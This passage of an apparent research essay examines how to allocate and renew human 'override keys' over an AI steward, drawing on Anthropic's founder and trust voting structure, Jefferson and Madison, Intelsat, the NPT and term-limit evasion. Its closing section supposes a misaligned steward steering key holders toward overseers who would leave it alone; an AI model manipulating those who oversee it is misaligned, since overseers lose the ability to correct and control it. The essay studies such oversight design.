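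Elections can change a seat's holder more abruptly. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, found that in nearly tied US House districts, electing one party's candidate instead of the other's changed the member's voting record by almost 50 points on a 100-point scale of liberalism. A small shift among voters could similarly replace a key holder who trusted the steward with one who wanted to dissolve it.

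A key that comes with an office passes automatically. Control over American nuclear weapons moves to the new president at noon on January 20, even if the outgoing president objects. This avoids a separate fight over each vacancy, but voters usually choose the officeholder for reasons unrelated to the key. Anyone who captures the office also gets the key.

If seats lapse, power shifts to whoever is left. Suppose nine founders hold one key each and six must agree to an override. Once four seats have lapsed, the five remaining holders are too few to reach six, so no one can correct the steward. If the rule instead requires two-thirds of the remaining seats, two people can dissolve the steward once only three holders remain.

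### Who will control Anthropic after its founders?

Anthropic has combined a seat that lapses with a body that chooses its own successors. In September 2026 it asked shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gave the details on October 26. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

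Any four of the seven founders can decide how their share votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say.

| | Founders' share | Trust's share |
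|---|---|---|
| What it controls | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the directors the trust does not elect | Election of four of the seven directors |
| Who decides how to use it | A majority of the founders | Five trustees |
| Who chooses successors | Nobody | The trustees |
| What ends it | Fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days | No fixed date, but an amendment could |

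The founders' power therefore ends after five of them leave. Until then, it becomes concentrated in fewer people as founders leave. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a majority of the "continuing founders", which would be four of seven today but two of three just before the share lapses.

Once it lapses, public shareholders will elect the directors that the trust does not, though the trust would still choose the majority. The board will also switch to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he sees the trust as a body more for good governance than for AI safety.

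*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Even with one-year terms, the trustees can keep choosing people who agree with them, as in the right-hand column of the seven-holder example. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

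An appointing body can also lose influence by delaying an appointment. A director left Anthropic's board in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the founders, could normally break a tie under the rules that loops describes, which predate the public offering.

It is harder to say what could end the trust's power. Before the offering, the company's certificate of incorporation let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. So while the founders' share exists, the trust may be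 less secure than the missing end date suggests. The filing also provides for a future without the trust's share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes it.

OpenAI's commercial arm has a simpler arrangement on paper, where its nonprofit foundation appoints and removes every director. But Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so the directors largely appoint themselves. Formal control over appointments can also fail under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors objected. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

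### Expiry by date or by departure

Many companies give their founders extra votes through a second class of shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Some companies set a date when the founders' extra votes end. At Groupon, an online discount company, the shares merged into a single class in 2016, five years after it went public.

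Anthropic's rule depends on founders leaving rather than on a date. The next table gives estimates of how long the founders' power would last if each founder had the same chance of leaving every year, independently of the others.

| Chance that a founder leaves in a given year | Power still in force after 7 years | After 20 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 96% | 54 years |
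| 5% | 97% | 49% | 21 years |
| 10% | 74% | 4% | 10 years |

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, recommends that extra votes expire within seven years. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so under that recommendation its extra votes would expire by November 2033. The departure rule would almost certainly last longer, unless founders left at a rate of 10% a year or more. If all seven founders were 40 years old and stayed until they died, the fifth death would come in about 45 years at ordinary American death rates.

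Evidence from share prices gives some support to founder control with an end date. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders had extra votes forever had lower valuations than those where the extra votes had an expiry date. Founders may be most valuable early on, while the company still depends on their plans. But companies choose their own voting rules, so other differences between them could explain both results. Share prices also measure value to investors, who would not bear most of the harm if a company's AI hurt other people.

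An end date works only if the person losing power cannot move it. In 2025 The Trade Desk, an advertising company, asked its shareholders to move the expiry of its extra voting rights from that December to 2035. Its chief executive already controlled nearly half of the votes. For override keys, founders could make a special power end on a fixed date or after a set number of departures, whichever came first, so that a holder who lived much longer than expected could not delay the end.

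### Has death limited entrenched power?

Anthropic's departure rule assumes that founders eventually leave, if only by dying. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill argues that death has been "a natural brake" on lasting power and that advanced AI could remove it. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Powerful people seldom change their values much.
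2. Death eventually forces them to hand over their power.
3. Their successors usually have different values.
4. New technology will let holders avoid death, or choose what their successors want.

MacAskill describes several ways the fourth premise could come true. A digital mind does not age, and its owner can move it to new hardware when the old wears out. Medicine might also stop aging in humans. Parents and developers could design new beings to share their own preferences. People might alter their own minds so that they could never change their political or religious views. He isn't very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

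Surveys give mixed support to the first premise. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analyzed 183 attitudes and behaviors that an American survey had tracked in the same people. Most apparent changes were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues. If that pattern holds, much of the lasting change in public opinion must come from younger generations replacing older ones, which demographers call cohort replacement.

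Same-sex marriage is an exception. Support among Americans rose from about 12% in 1988 to about 46% in 2010. In *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, Baunach (2012) found that most of the increase came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. But the calculation doesn't show what would have happened in a population without any young people, and some older Americans may have changed their minds because of their children.

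Key holders would be a small and unusual group, so evidence about people with lifelong power may be a better guide to how their views would change than opinion surveys. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) found that nearly every justice since the 1930s had moved left or right while on the court, and some had changed direction more than once. Long-serving key holders can change their views, but not necessarily in the same direction as the public.

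Long-serving people may also keep others out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died while active in research. After a death, scientists who had never worked with the dead researcher published about 8% more in that researcher's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. These outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader. The study examined research topics, not moral views, but potential reformers might defer to an eminent key holder in the same way.

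The third premise is weaker than it appears. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92% of cases, because members of a ruling party or family usually have strong reasons to agree on a successor who will protect their positions. Policy can still change a great deal within a surviving regime, as it did in China after Mao Zedong died in 1976.

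Death therefore seems to matter most where someone has power for life and the successor comes from outside that person's circle. A group that chooses its own successors may already be able to preserve its views for centuries, and technology could make this more reliable. In the seven-holder example, if holders misjudge their successors 10% of the time, the majority has about a 1 in 370 chance of switching sides at each handover. If they could design successors who turned out differently than intended only 1% of the time, that chance would fall to about 1 in 3 million. This assumes that errors are independent, but a design flaw could affect all seven successors at once, though it would not necessarily make them better.

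Another objection, from a reader who commented on MacAskill's summary, is that immortal holders with conflicting values might keep competing, which would keep changing the balance among them. That could happen if they competed for territory or resources, but it is less likely if each has a guaranteed seat and the steward enforces the allocation.

### Terms in years, and limits on copies

The simplest response to longer lives is to fix terms in years rather than for life. Life tenure on the US Supreme Court has already lengthened, even though the Constitution's text on tenure has not changed. Calabresi and Lindgren (2006), in *Term Limits for the Supreme Court*, calculated that justices who left the court before 1970 had served an average of about 15 years, while those who left afterward had served about 26. Thomas Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire about once a generation has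 a similar weakness, since he derived the interval from death rates.

If nine key holders each served a single term of 18 years, one seat would open every two years. A lifetime ban on returning would exclude only 50 people per century, so it would not exhaust the supply of candidates even if nobody died. Fixed terms would also stop holders from waiting for a sympathetic government before they retired, provided that anyone who filled an early vacancy served only the rest of the original term.

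Term limits would achieve much less if a digital holder could serve for 18 years and then hand over to a copy that had never held office. The rules would have to treat all copies of a mind as one person, so that none could serve after another had completed a term and no two could hold seats at the same time. Deciding when a copy has become a different person is as hard here as it is when allocating citizens' votes, but a strict test does less harm because a candidate who fails it loses only the chance to hold one of nine seats, rather than a vote.

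Minds that are not copies may still share their maker's values. The founders could extend Arbitrum's cap on seats per organization to minds designed by the same company or government. In a body that needed six of nine keys to act, the cap would be three seats. The cap would be easy to apply to AI systems with a known developer but hard to apply to a mind of uncertain origin. Even reserving every seat for biological humans might not solve the problem, since parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences.

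Barring key holders from choosing their successors addresses the problem that term limits leave unsolved. The bar would need to cover indirect choices, such as designing a candidate or appointing the people who will choose. Popes, for example, appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope, although cardinals lose that vote at 80.

Italy's Constitutional Court comes close to combining these remedies. Its 15 judges serve nonrenewable nine-year terms. Parliament elects five, the president appoints five, and judges of the country's highest ordinary and administrative courts elect five. Similarly, three separate institutions could each choose three members of a nine-seat override body. A faction that controlled one institution would have three keys, one too few to block an override that needed six, but a faction that controlled two could carry out an override alone.

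When several bodies divide the choice, any of them can fall behind. In 2015 the Italian parliament needed more than 30 ballots to fill three vacancies on the Constitutional Court. The founders could give each body a deadline and let another body make the appointment if the deadline is missed, but a faction that controlled the substitute would then have a reason to cause delays. Drawing at random from a pre-approved list of candidates would remove that incentive, unless the same faction had written the list.

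## Do review clauses and expiry dates work?

A deadline can apply to the whole allocation as well as to a single vacancy. A review clause requires people to reconsider the allocation at a set time or event. An expiry clause ends the allocation at that point unless they renew it. If either process finishes without agreement, a default outcome applies, and that default often matters more than the date.

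### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, argued that one generation cannot bind the next. His *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the idea that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden those who come after them. Jefferson concluded that a nation's debts, laws and constitution are valid only until most of the adults who could have agreed to them have died.

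To find out how long that takes, Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. He calculated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing a constitution for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

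The same calculation gives roughly 30 years for the United States today, and no limit for a society in which nobody ages. But Jefferson's reason for the limit suggests another test, whether the original adults are still a majority of living adults. In his society, where the population never changes, the two tests give the same date. If nobody died and the number of adults doubled every ten years, the original adults would lose their majority after ten years.

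Jefferson expected the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that repeal is hard because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. He considered a law with an end date "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

Madison answered in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He accepted that such obstacles hold up legislation, but pointed out that they would hold up renewals too. If a legislature failed to renew its laws in time, most property rights would vanish, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. An expiring constitution might leave the country without a government for a time, and it would never last long enough for people to respect it out of habit. He also thought that some debts, such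 as those taken on to repel an invasion, should outlive the people who incurred them, because later generations benefit too.

So both men expected inertia to favor the default. Jefferson worried that people would be unable to repeal a bad constitution, while Madison worried that a good one would expire because they could not renew it.

Madison argued that people who do not object to a constitution tacitly accept it, and that majority rule itself depends on such consent, since nobody asks each new adult to agree to it. This argument is reasonable for citizens who can vote for change, but much weaker for a state without an override key, because its objections would not count under the amendment rule.

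### Twenty years, or a certain amount of computing

MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Because AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, he wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period unless people reauthorize them. He thinks this is most useful for questions nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights AIs should have, who should own resources in space, and perhaps how to govern an AGI project.

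The period could be 20 years, or it could end after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. A limit based on computing would arrive sooner as AI sped up events. Suppose an allocation lasts until the world has used 20 times as much computing as it used in the first year, and the yearly amount doubles every year. The allocation would expire after a little over four years. If each renewal allowed the same amount of computing, the second period would last about a year and the fourth would last less than five months.

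Governments could not renegotiate at that pace. Enlarging the UN Security Council took more than 20 months from the General Assembly's vote to the last necessary ratification. A holder with many data centers could also bring the expiry date forward by running them harder, or delay it by leaving them idle. Founders could limit both problems by using the computing clock only to bring a review forward, and by requiring at least five years between reviews.

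### Who gains from delay?

Suppose two blocs, A and B, hold all the keys. A has 60% of the votes and B has 40%, but B has grown to the same size as A. The override is worth 100 a year to them together, and they benefit in proportion to their votes. Any new allocation they both endorsed would be worth 110, because more people would accept decisions about the steward. B proposes an equal division, which would give each bloc 55.

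If the old allocation continues while they talk, A gets 60 in each year of delay, 5 more than B is offering, so A has no reason to hurry. If the allocation lapses instead, and nobody benefits from an override until they agree on a new one, A loses 55 a year by delaying.

The default also affects the terms they eventually reach. Economists often assume that two bargainers split equally whatever an agreement adds to what they would have without one. The table applies this assumption to four defaults.

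| If the talks fail | A and B get without a deal | A and B get with a deal | A's share of votes after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old allocation continues | 60 and 40 | 65 and 45 | 59% |
| It lapses, which hurts both equally | 0 and 0 | 55 and 55 | 50% |
| It lapses, which hurts B more | 20 and −10 | 70 and 40 | 64% |
| An equal division takes effect | 50 and 50 | 55 and 55 | 50% |

When the old allocation continues, A gives up only one percentage point of the votes, however much B has grown. If a lapse would hurt both equally, they divide the votes equally. But if B's hospitals and power grid depend on the steward and A has alternatives, the threat of a lapse leaves B with fewer votes than it started with. An expiry clause helps the bloc that a lapse would hurt least, which may be the one that already has too many votes.

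An equal division that takes effect automatically leads to the same deal as a lapse that hurts both blocs, without the risk that the override stops working. But the blocs would have to agree on that default beforehand, and A would see what it was giving up.

### Why the United States gave way at Intelsat

The Intelsat agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, guaranteed that its share would not fall below 50.5%, and committed the members to negotiating permanent arrangements later. The interim rules stayed in force in the meantime, so by the reasoning above we would expect the United States to have stalled the negotiations.

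The Intelsat talks were slow. They opened in February 1969 and needed three conferences, a preparatory committee and a working group, which drafted a text based on a compromise from Japan and Australia. The final agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. Management of the satellites also passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat after a transition that lasted until 1979.

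According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States had agreed to renegotiate because it wanted a quick success in the space race and cared most about early decisions, particularly the choice of satellite. American officials wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, since these needed simpler ground stations and could serve poorer countries. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the European states accepted a weak position in 1964 in return for a chance to bargain from a stronger one later. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

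By 1969 the United States had the satellite system it wanted, covering every inhabited continent. It probably also had more to lose from a quarrel than from a smaller share of the vote, because the network depended on other countries to build ground stations and send their calls through it.

The promise was also fairly specific. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the alternatives, which it did in December 1968, and the US government then had to convene a conference. This didn't require a vote on whether to hold one. UN members did have to vote on whether to hold a conference to review the Charter, and in 1955 they agreed to hold it at an "appropriate time" but never did.

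A leading AI power might similarly accept less influence later in exchange for early control, but Forethought notes that it would be less willing if it expected its lead to grow. The trade could also be worse for everyone else. After Intelsat chose its satellites, its members still had decades of decisions to make about prices, contracts and new technology. But if the early decisions about a steward determined its goals, the other members might gain votes only after the most important choice had been made.

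### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's only deadline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-armed states, the same five that have permanent seats on the Security Council, and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of members, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not specify what would happen if they failed to decide, so everyone who valued the treaty had a reason to agree on something.

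In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a formal vote. More than 100 states had sponsored that option. Indonesia and ten others had wanted renewable periods of 25 years, which would have given states without nuclear weapons another chance to press for disarmament in 2020. To win broad support for permanence, the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament goals, more thorough reviews every five years, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

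The reviews continue, but the treaty remains in force whatever their outcome. The last three ended without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, which was part of the 1995 bargain. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

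The most recent conference ran from April 28 to May 22, 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of a final document (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*). The United States insisted that the text fault Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the failed document very modest. It would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for the agreements members reached in 1995, 2000 and 2010.

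Permanence may still have been the right choice. If the treaty had been due to end in 2020, some states might have started weapons programs in preparation, much as Madison expected property to lose value before a law expired. But the deadline had given the states without nuclear weapons leverage, and by agreeing to make the treaty permanent, they ruled out another deadline. Founders who want an allocation to be reviewed repeatedly would have to prevent any single review from making it permanent.

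### Asking voters whether to start again

Fourteen American states must regularly ask their voters whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. The interval is ten years in five states, 16 in Michigan and 20 in the other eight. If voters refuse, the constitution stays as it is.

Voters asked whether to call a state constitutional convention now nearly always refuse. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes from 1965 to 1984, seven of which led to a convention. None of the 36 votes it lists from 1986 to 2022 did. In 2024, Rhode Islanders rejected a convention by 62.4% to 37.6%, according to the state's official results (*2024 General Election*).

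On November 3, 2026, Michigan voted on whether to hold a constitutional convention. With 15% of votes counted, 75.5% were against, and the Associated Press called the result (Dailey 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). The opponents included Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan. Labor, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million on the campaign (House 2026, *Michigan elections*). They argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing the abortion right that voters added in 2022. The question will return in 2042 (Citizens Research Council 2026, *Michigan Constitutional Issues*).

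On the same day, Michigan's voters approved a law that bans campaign spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors, so they were not against change in general. They knew what that law would do, whereas a convention could have proposed almost anything. Groups on both sides of the abortion debate had something to lose in the existing constitution, or feared what the other side might add.

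A review of override keys could meet the same resistance. If it could change the seats, the weights and the threshold at once, even a holder that wanted more votes might prefer no change. A review limited to the weights would worry fewer holders.

Legislatures have also refused to hold some of these votes or reinterpreted the results. Oklahoma's constitution required a vote in 1990, but the legislature refused to hold it. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against it. Both legislatures argued that a convention needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who skipped the question, and neither state held a convention.

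State constitutional conventions used to be common. *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (Dinan, 2022) counts 250 since the 1770s. Three of them, in New Hampshire and Georgia in the 1790s, took place because a constitution required a convention by a certain date, with no separate decision on whether to hold one. In Vermont, voters elected a "council of censors" every seven years to examine the constitution. The council met 13 times between 1785 and 1869 and called another ten of the conventions. Several of those ten rejected most of the council's proposals, and the last one abolished the council.

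A review is therefore more likely to happen if it is automatic, or if a body with no other job decides whether to hold it. Even then, the review may change little. According to Dinan, unequal legislative districts were the most common reason for holding conventions, and the legislators who benefited from those districts usually resisted. They gave way after years of public pressure, and in a few cases after mob violence or threats of secession. Once conventions met, Rhode Island's in 1834 could not agree on new districts, and Virginia's in 1829–30 barely changed the old ones. Delegates often came from the same unequal districts as the legislators.

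In the 1960s the US Supreme Court required districts with equal populations, so legislators could no longer protect the old districts by refusing to hold a convention. Dinan cites the political scientist Albert Sturm, who thought this removed a principal obstacle to holding conventions. Several states held them soon afterward.

| Case | What triggers the decision | If nobody agrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
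| Intelsat, 1964 | A report, then a conference | Interim shares continue | US share capped at 40% in 1973 |
| NPT, 1970 | 25 years in force | The text does not say | Permanent since 1995 |
| NPT reviews since 1995 | Every five years | The treaty continues | No agreed document in 2015, 2022 or 2026 |
| UN Charter review | Tenth annual session | The Charter continues | Approved in 1955, never held |
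| State convention votes | Every 10, 16 or 20 years | The constitution continues | No conventions from 38 votes since 1986 |

Among the cases in the table where the old rules continued by default, only Intelsat led to a new distribution of power, at least in recent decades. Its leading member had agreed to the change in principle before taking on that role, and needed the others' cooperation. Five cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, but they give little reason to rely on a review clause alone.

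### Deadlines in proposals for AI

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project sets a deadline of five years after AGI or 2045 for replacing its interim arrangements. It does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the interim shares continue, the United States benefits from each year of delay because it keeps its 52% of the votes. If they lapse, members lose their votes but keep the data centers on their territory, half of which are in the United States according to MacAskill's summary.

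The members might also disagree about whether the five years had begun, since AI will probably be able to do most economically useful tasks long before it can do all of them. If the project's board settled the question by an ordinary vote, the United States could decide alone that AGI had not arrived.

Intelsat suggests a default that would be easy to write. If the members had not agreed on a replacement by the deadline, the American share would fall to 40% and the other members' shares would rise in proportion, from a total of 48% to 60%. The United States could still block major decisions, which need two-thirds, but it could no longer decide everything else alone. This would give it a reason to negotiate before the deadline, without anyone losing the ability to stop the AI.

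A review five years after AGI may also come too late. Intelsat's other members gained bargaining power while they waited. But if AGI quickly gave one country most of the world's economic and military power, the others would have little to offer or withhold by the time the review began.

MacAskill has sketched a different plan that would hold the negotiations earlier. Governments would define the start of an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI's own contribution to research. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data, would decide when AI had reached that point. The United States would commit in advance to then pausing frontier development for one month and hosting a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The convention would draft treaties on matters such as who may have superintelligence,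 how to protect democracy once armies no longer need people, and what rights digital minds should have.

The plan's main attraction is its timing. MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment, but late enough for politicians to take the subject seriously and for AI to help them think. He acknowledges that a one-month pause could come too late if progress took only days or weeks, or might be too long if the leading country were only a few months ahead. A reader objected that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion that never came.

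If development resumes after a month whether or not the delegates agree, the leading country can wait out the talks. Countries that are behind can stall while they catch up if the pause instead continues until there is an agreement. MacAskill allows for an extension, but the United States would find it much harder to accept a pause that other countries could extend against its wishes. The short limit makes the plan more feasible, but it also removes most of the pressure to settle.

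The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would halt work on superintelligence until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, rather than until a set date. Meeting that condition might require a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the exact conditions open. Continuing by default makes sense for a halt, since a missed review would only leave AI restricted for longer. If a steward's authority also continued by default, a missed review would leave the original key holders in power.

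### What if the keys expire first?

The first Bank of the United States shows the harm an unplanned gap can do. Congress chartered it in 1791 for 20 years. In 1811 the House put off renewal by one vote, and the vice president broke a Senate tie by voting against the bank. The country went to war with Britain the next year and had serious trouble borrowing and moving money. Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, and President Madison signed the law, although he had argued in 1791 that the first bank was unconstitutional.

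A gap in the power to override a steward could be far more dangerous. Human institutions often carry on after their legal authority ends. Lebanon's parliament, elected in 2009 for four years, extended its own term three times and sat until 2018. A steward that followed its rules exactly would not allow such an extension, so nobody could legally correct it until the holders agreed on a new allocation.

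Some holders might want the override power to lapse. Suppose renewal needs six of nine votes, and four holders want to protect the steward from interference. Those four could end the power by refusing once to renew the allocation, without having to vote against each override.

The simplest precaution is to give the steward's mandate its own expiry date, at the same time as the keys or slightly before, so that the steward could not keep working without oversight. But a sudden stop could be disastrous for people who depended on it for food or electricity, so the steward would need instructions to maintain essential services and hand over everything else. This arrangement would give both sides of a negotiation a reason to avoid a lapse, though the side that relied more on the steward would still be in the weaker position.

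It would be safer still if the override never lapsed. The founders could write a fallback allocation that takes effect at the deadline, such as equal votes for every seat or votes based on a formula. They could also reduce the favored holder's share gradually. In the example of the two blocs, A's share might fall by two percentage points for each year without agreement, from 60% to 50% over five years. A would lose by delaying, and the required number of holders, such as six of the nine, could still use the override at any time.

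The old allocation could still apply to ordering a temporary pause while the votes needed for bigger decisions were in dispute. A holder with too many votes would keep some of its advantage, but only over pauses, which the others could reverse once they agreed on new shares.

Starting renewal talks early would help too. Madison noted that expiring laws would need new acts "regularly anticipating the end of the term". If the holders had to vote on renewal two years before the deadline, they would have time to try again if the first vote failed. They might instead be tempted to pass one extension after another, and the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 shows the risk of doing so. The Act required states and counties selected by a formula to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress intended this requirement to be temporary but renewed it four times. The renewals of 1982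 and 2006 left the formula unchanged, probably because updating it would have started a fight over which states to include. The formula still relied on data from 1972 and earlier when the Supreme Court struck it down in 2013 for being out of date.

Congress had met every deadline without revising the part that most needed it. A renewal rule for override keys could prevent this by allowing one short extension, perhaps six months, before the fallback allocation applied. The favored holder would have to accept that rule when the keys were first allocated, which is when its bargaining position might be strongest. The United States accepted a promise of future talks in 1964, but nobody asked it to accept a specific smaller share if the talks failed.

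## How can an allocation be open to amendment without being open to capture?

People who want to control the steward could exploit the same amendment process that reformers need. If they could rewrite the list of key holders, they could fill it with allies without first winning a vote on any override, and then win later votes easily.

### How South Africa's government got its two-thirds

The South Africa Act of 1909, the country's first constitution, protected the voting rights of "Coloured" people (the official term for people of mixed descent) in the Cape Province. Parliament could remove these people from the common voters' roll, or change the protection itself, only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together.

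The National Party won the 1948 election on a platform of apartheid and wanted to move these voters onto a separate roll. *The Senate Farce* puts their number at about 40,000. Parliament passed a law to do this by simple majorities in 1951, and the country's highest court struck it down. Parliament then made itself a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges, but the judges struck down that law too. The government gained seats in the 1953 election but still lacked a two-thirds majority, and it could not persuade enough opposition members to vote with it.

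Taking away the vote required a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change who sat in the Senate. In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, used this gap. His Senate Act nearly doubled the chamber, doubled the number of senators the government appointed, and let the majority party in each province choose all of that province's senators. The old Senate passed the bill by 24 votes to 15 (The Press, *Senate Bill Passed*, 1955).

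| | Before the Senate Act | After |
|---|---|---|
| Senators | 48 | 89 |
| Government senators | 26 | 77 |
| Government's share of a joint sitting | about 58% | about 69% |

The enlarged Parliament removed the voters from the common roll in 1956 and repealed the protection. This time the court upheld the change, with one dissent, ruling that Parliament had the power to change the Senate and that its motive was irrelevant. The government had also enlarged the court to eleven judges as a precaution. Some of the government's supporters objected to the plan, including thirteen lecturers at the University of Pretoria who signed a petition, according to South African History Online's *18 May 1956*.

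The same trick would work on override keys. Suppose nine holders have one key each and an amendment needs six votes, but admitting a new holder needs only five. Five holders could admit one ally and reach six votes. If an amendment instead needed two-thirds of all seats, they would have to admit three allies to reach eight votes out of 12. MacAskill's draft treaty may have a similar gap if selling equity to companies can raise the US share of the votes without an amendment.

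Founders can close this gap by applying the amendment threshold to everything that determines the result of a vote, including who may join, who can be suspended and how to count absent members.

### How leaders escape term limits

Presidents who want to outstay their terms also tend to change the rules rather than break them. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 occasions in 106 countries since 2000 when a president's final term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of them successful, and no president who simply ignored the constitution.

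| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Sixteen presidents tried to abolish their term limit by amendment, and all of them succeeded. Fifteen asked for only one more term, and 11 failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the difference arises because only very powerful presidents attempt abolition, so it doesn't show that a bolder proposal is more likely to succeed.

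Only one national court stopped an attempt, in Colombia in 2010. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. An AI steward could weaken this defense, because it would keep enforcing a properly passed amendment regardless of protests, and its enforcers would not change sides.

On the other hand, a steward might be harder to fool with a bad interpretation. Term limits are clear, which very likely makes them easier to enforce, as Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011) argue in *Evasion of Executive Term Limits*. But clarity was not enough in El Salvador, where six provisions of the constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) recounts that the legislature replaced every judge of the constitutional chamber on a single day in May 2021. Four months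 later, the new judges ruled that the ban applied to the previous president and not the sitting one, Nayib Bukele. A steward that applied the text literally would presumably have rejected his candidacy in 2024.

The placeholder method usually failed because successors did not do as they were told. Key holders who could install copies of themselves would not have this problem.

Key holders might also be less likely to attack a term limit if they could return later. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that requires only a temporary exit. This counts against a lifetime ban on former key holders, although a ban would prevent a few people from taking turns holding the keys.

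### Could a steward influence who oversees it?

The holders would probably ask the steward for forecasts and advice, including about proposals to change the allocation. A misaligned steward could steer the holders toward overseers who would leave it alone. The people who write its instructions could do the same through a steward with no aims of its own. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how well existing AI changes people's minds.

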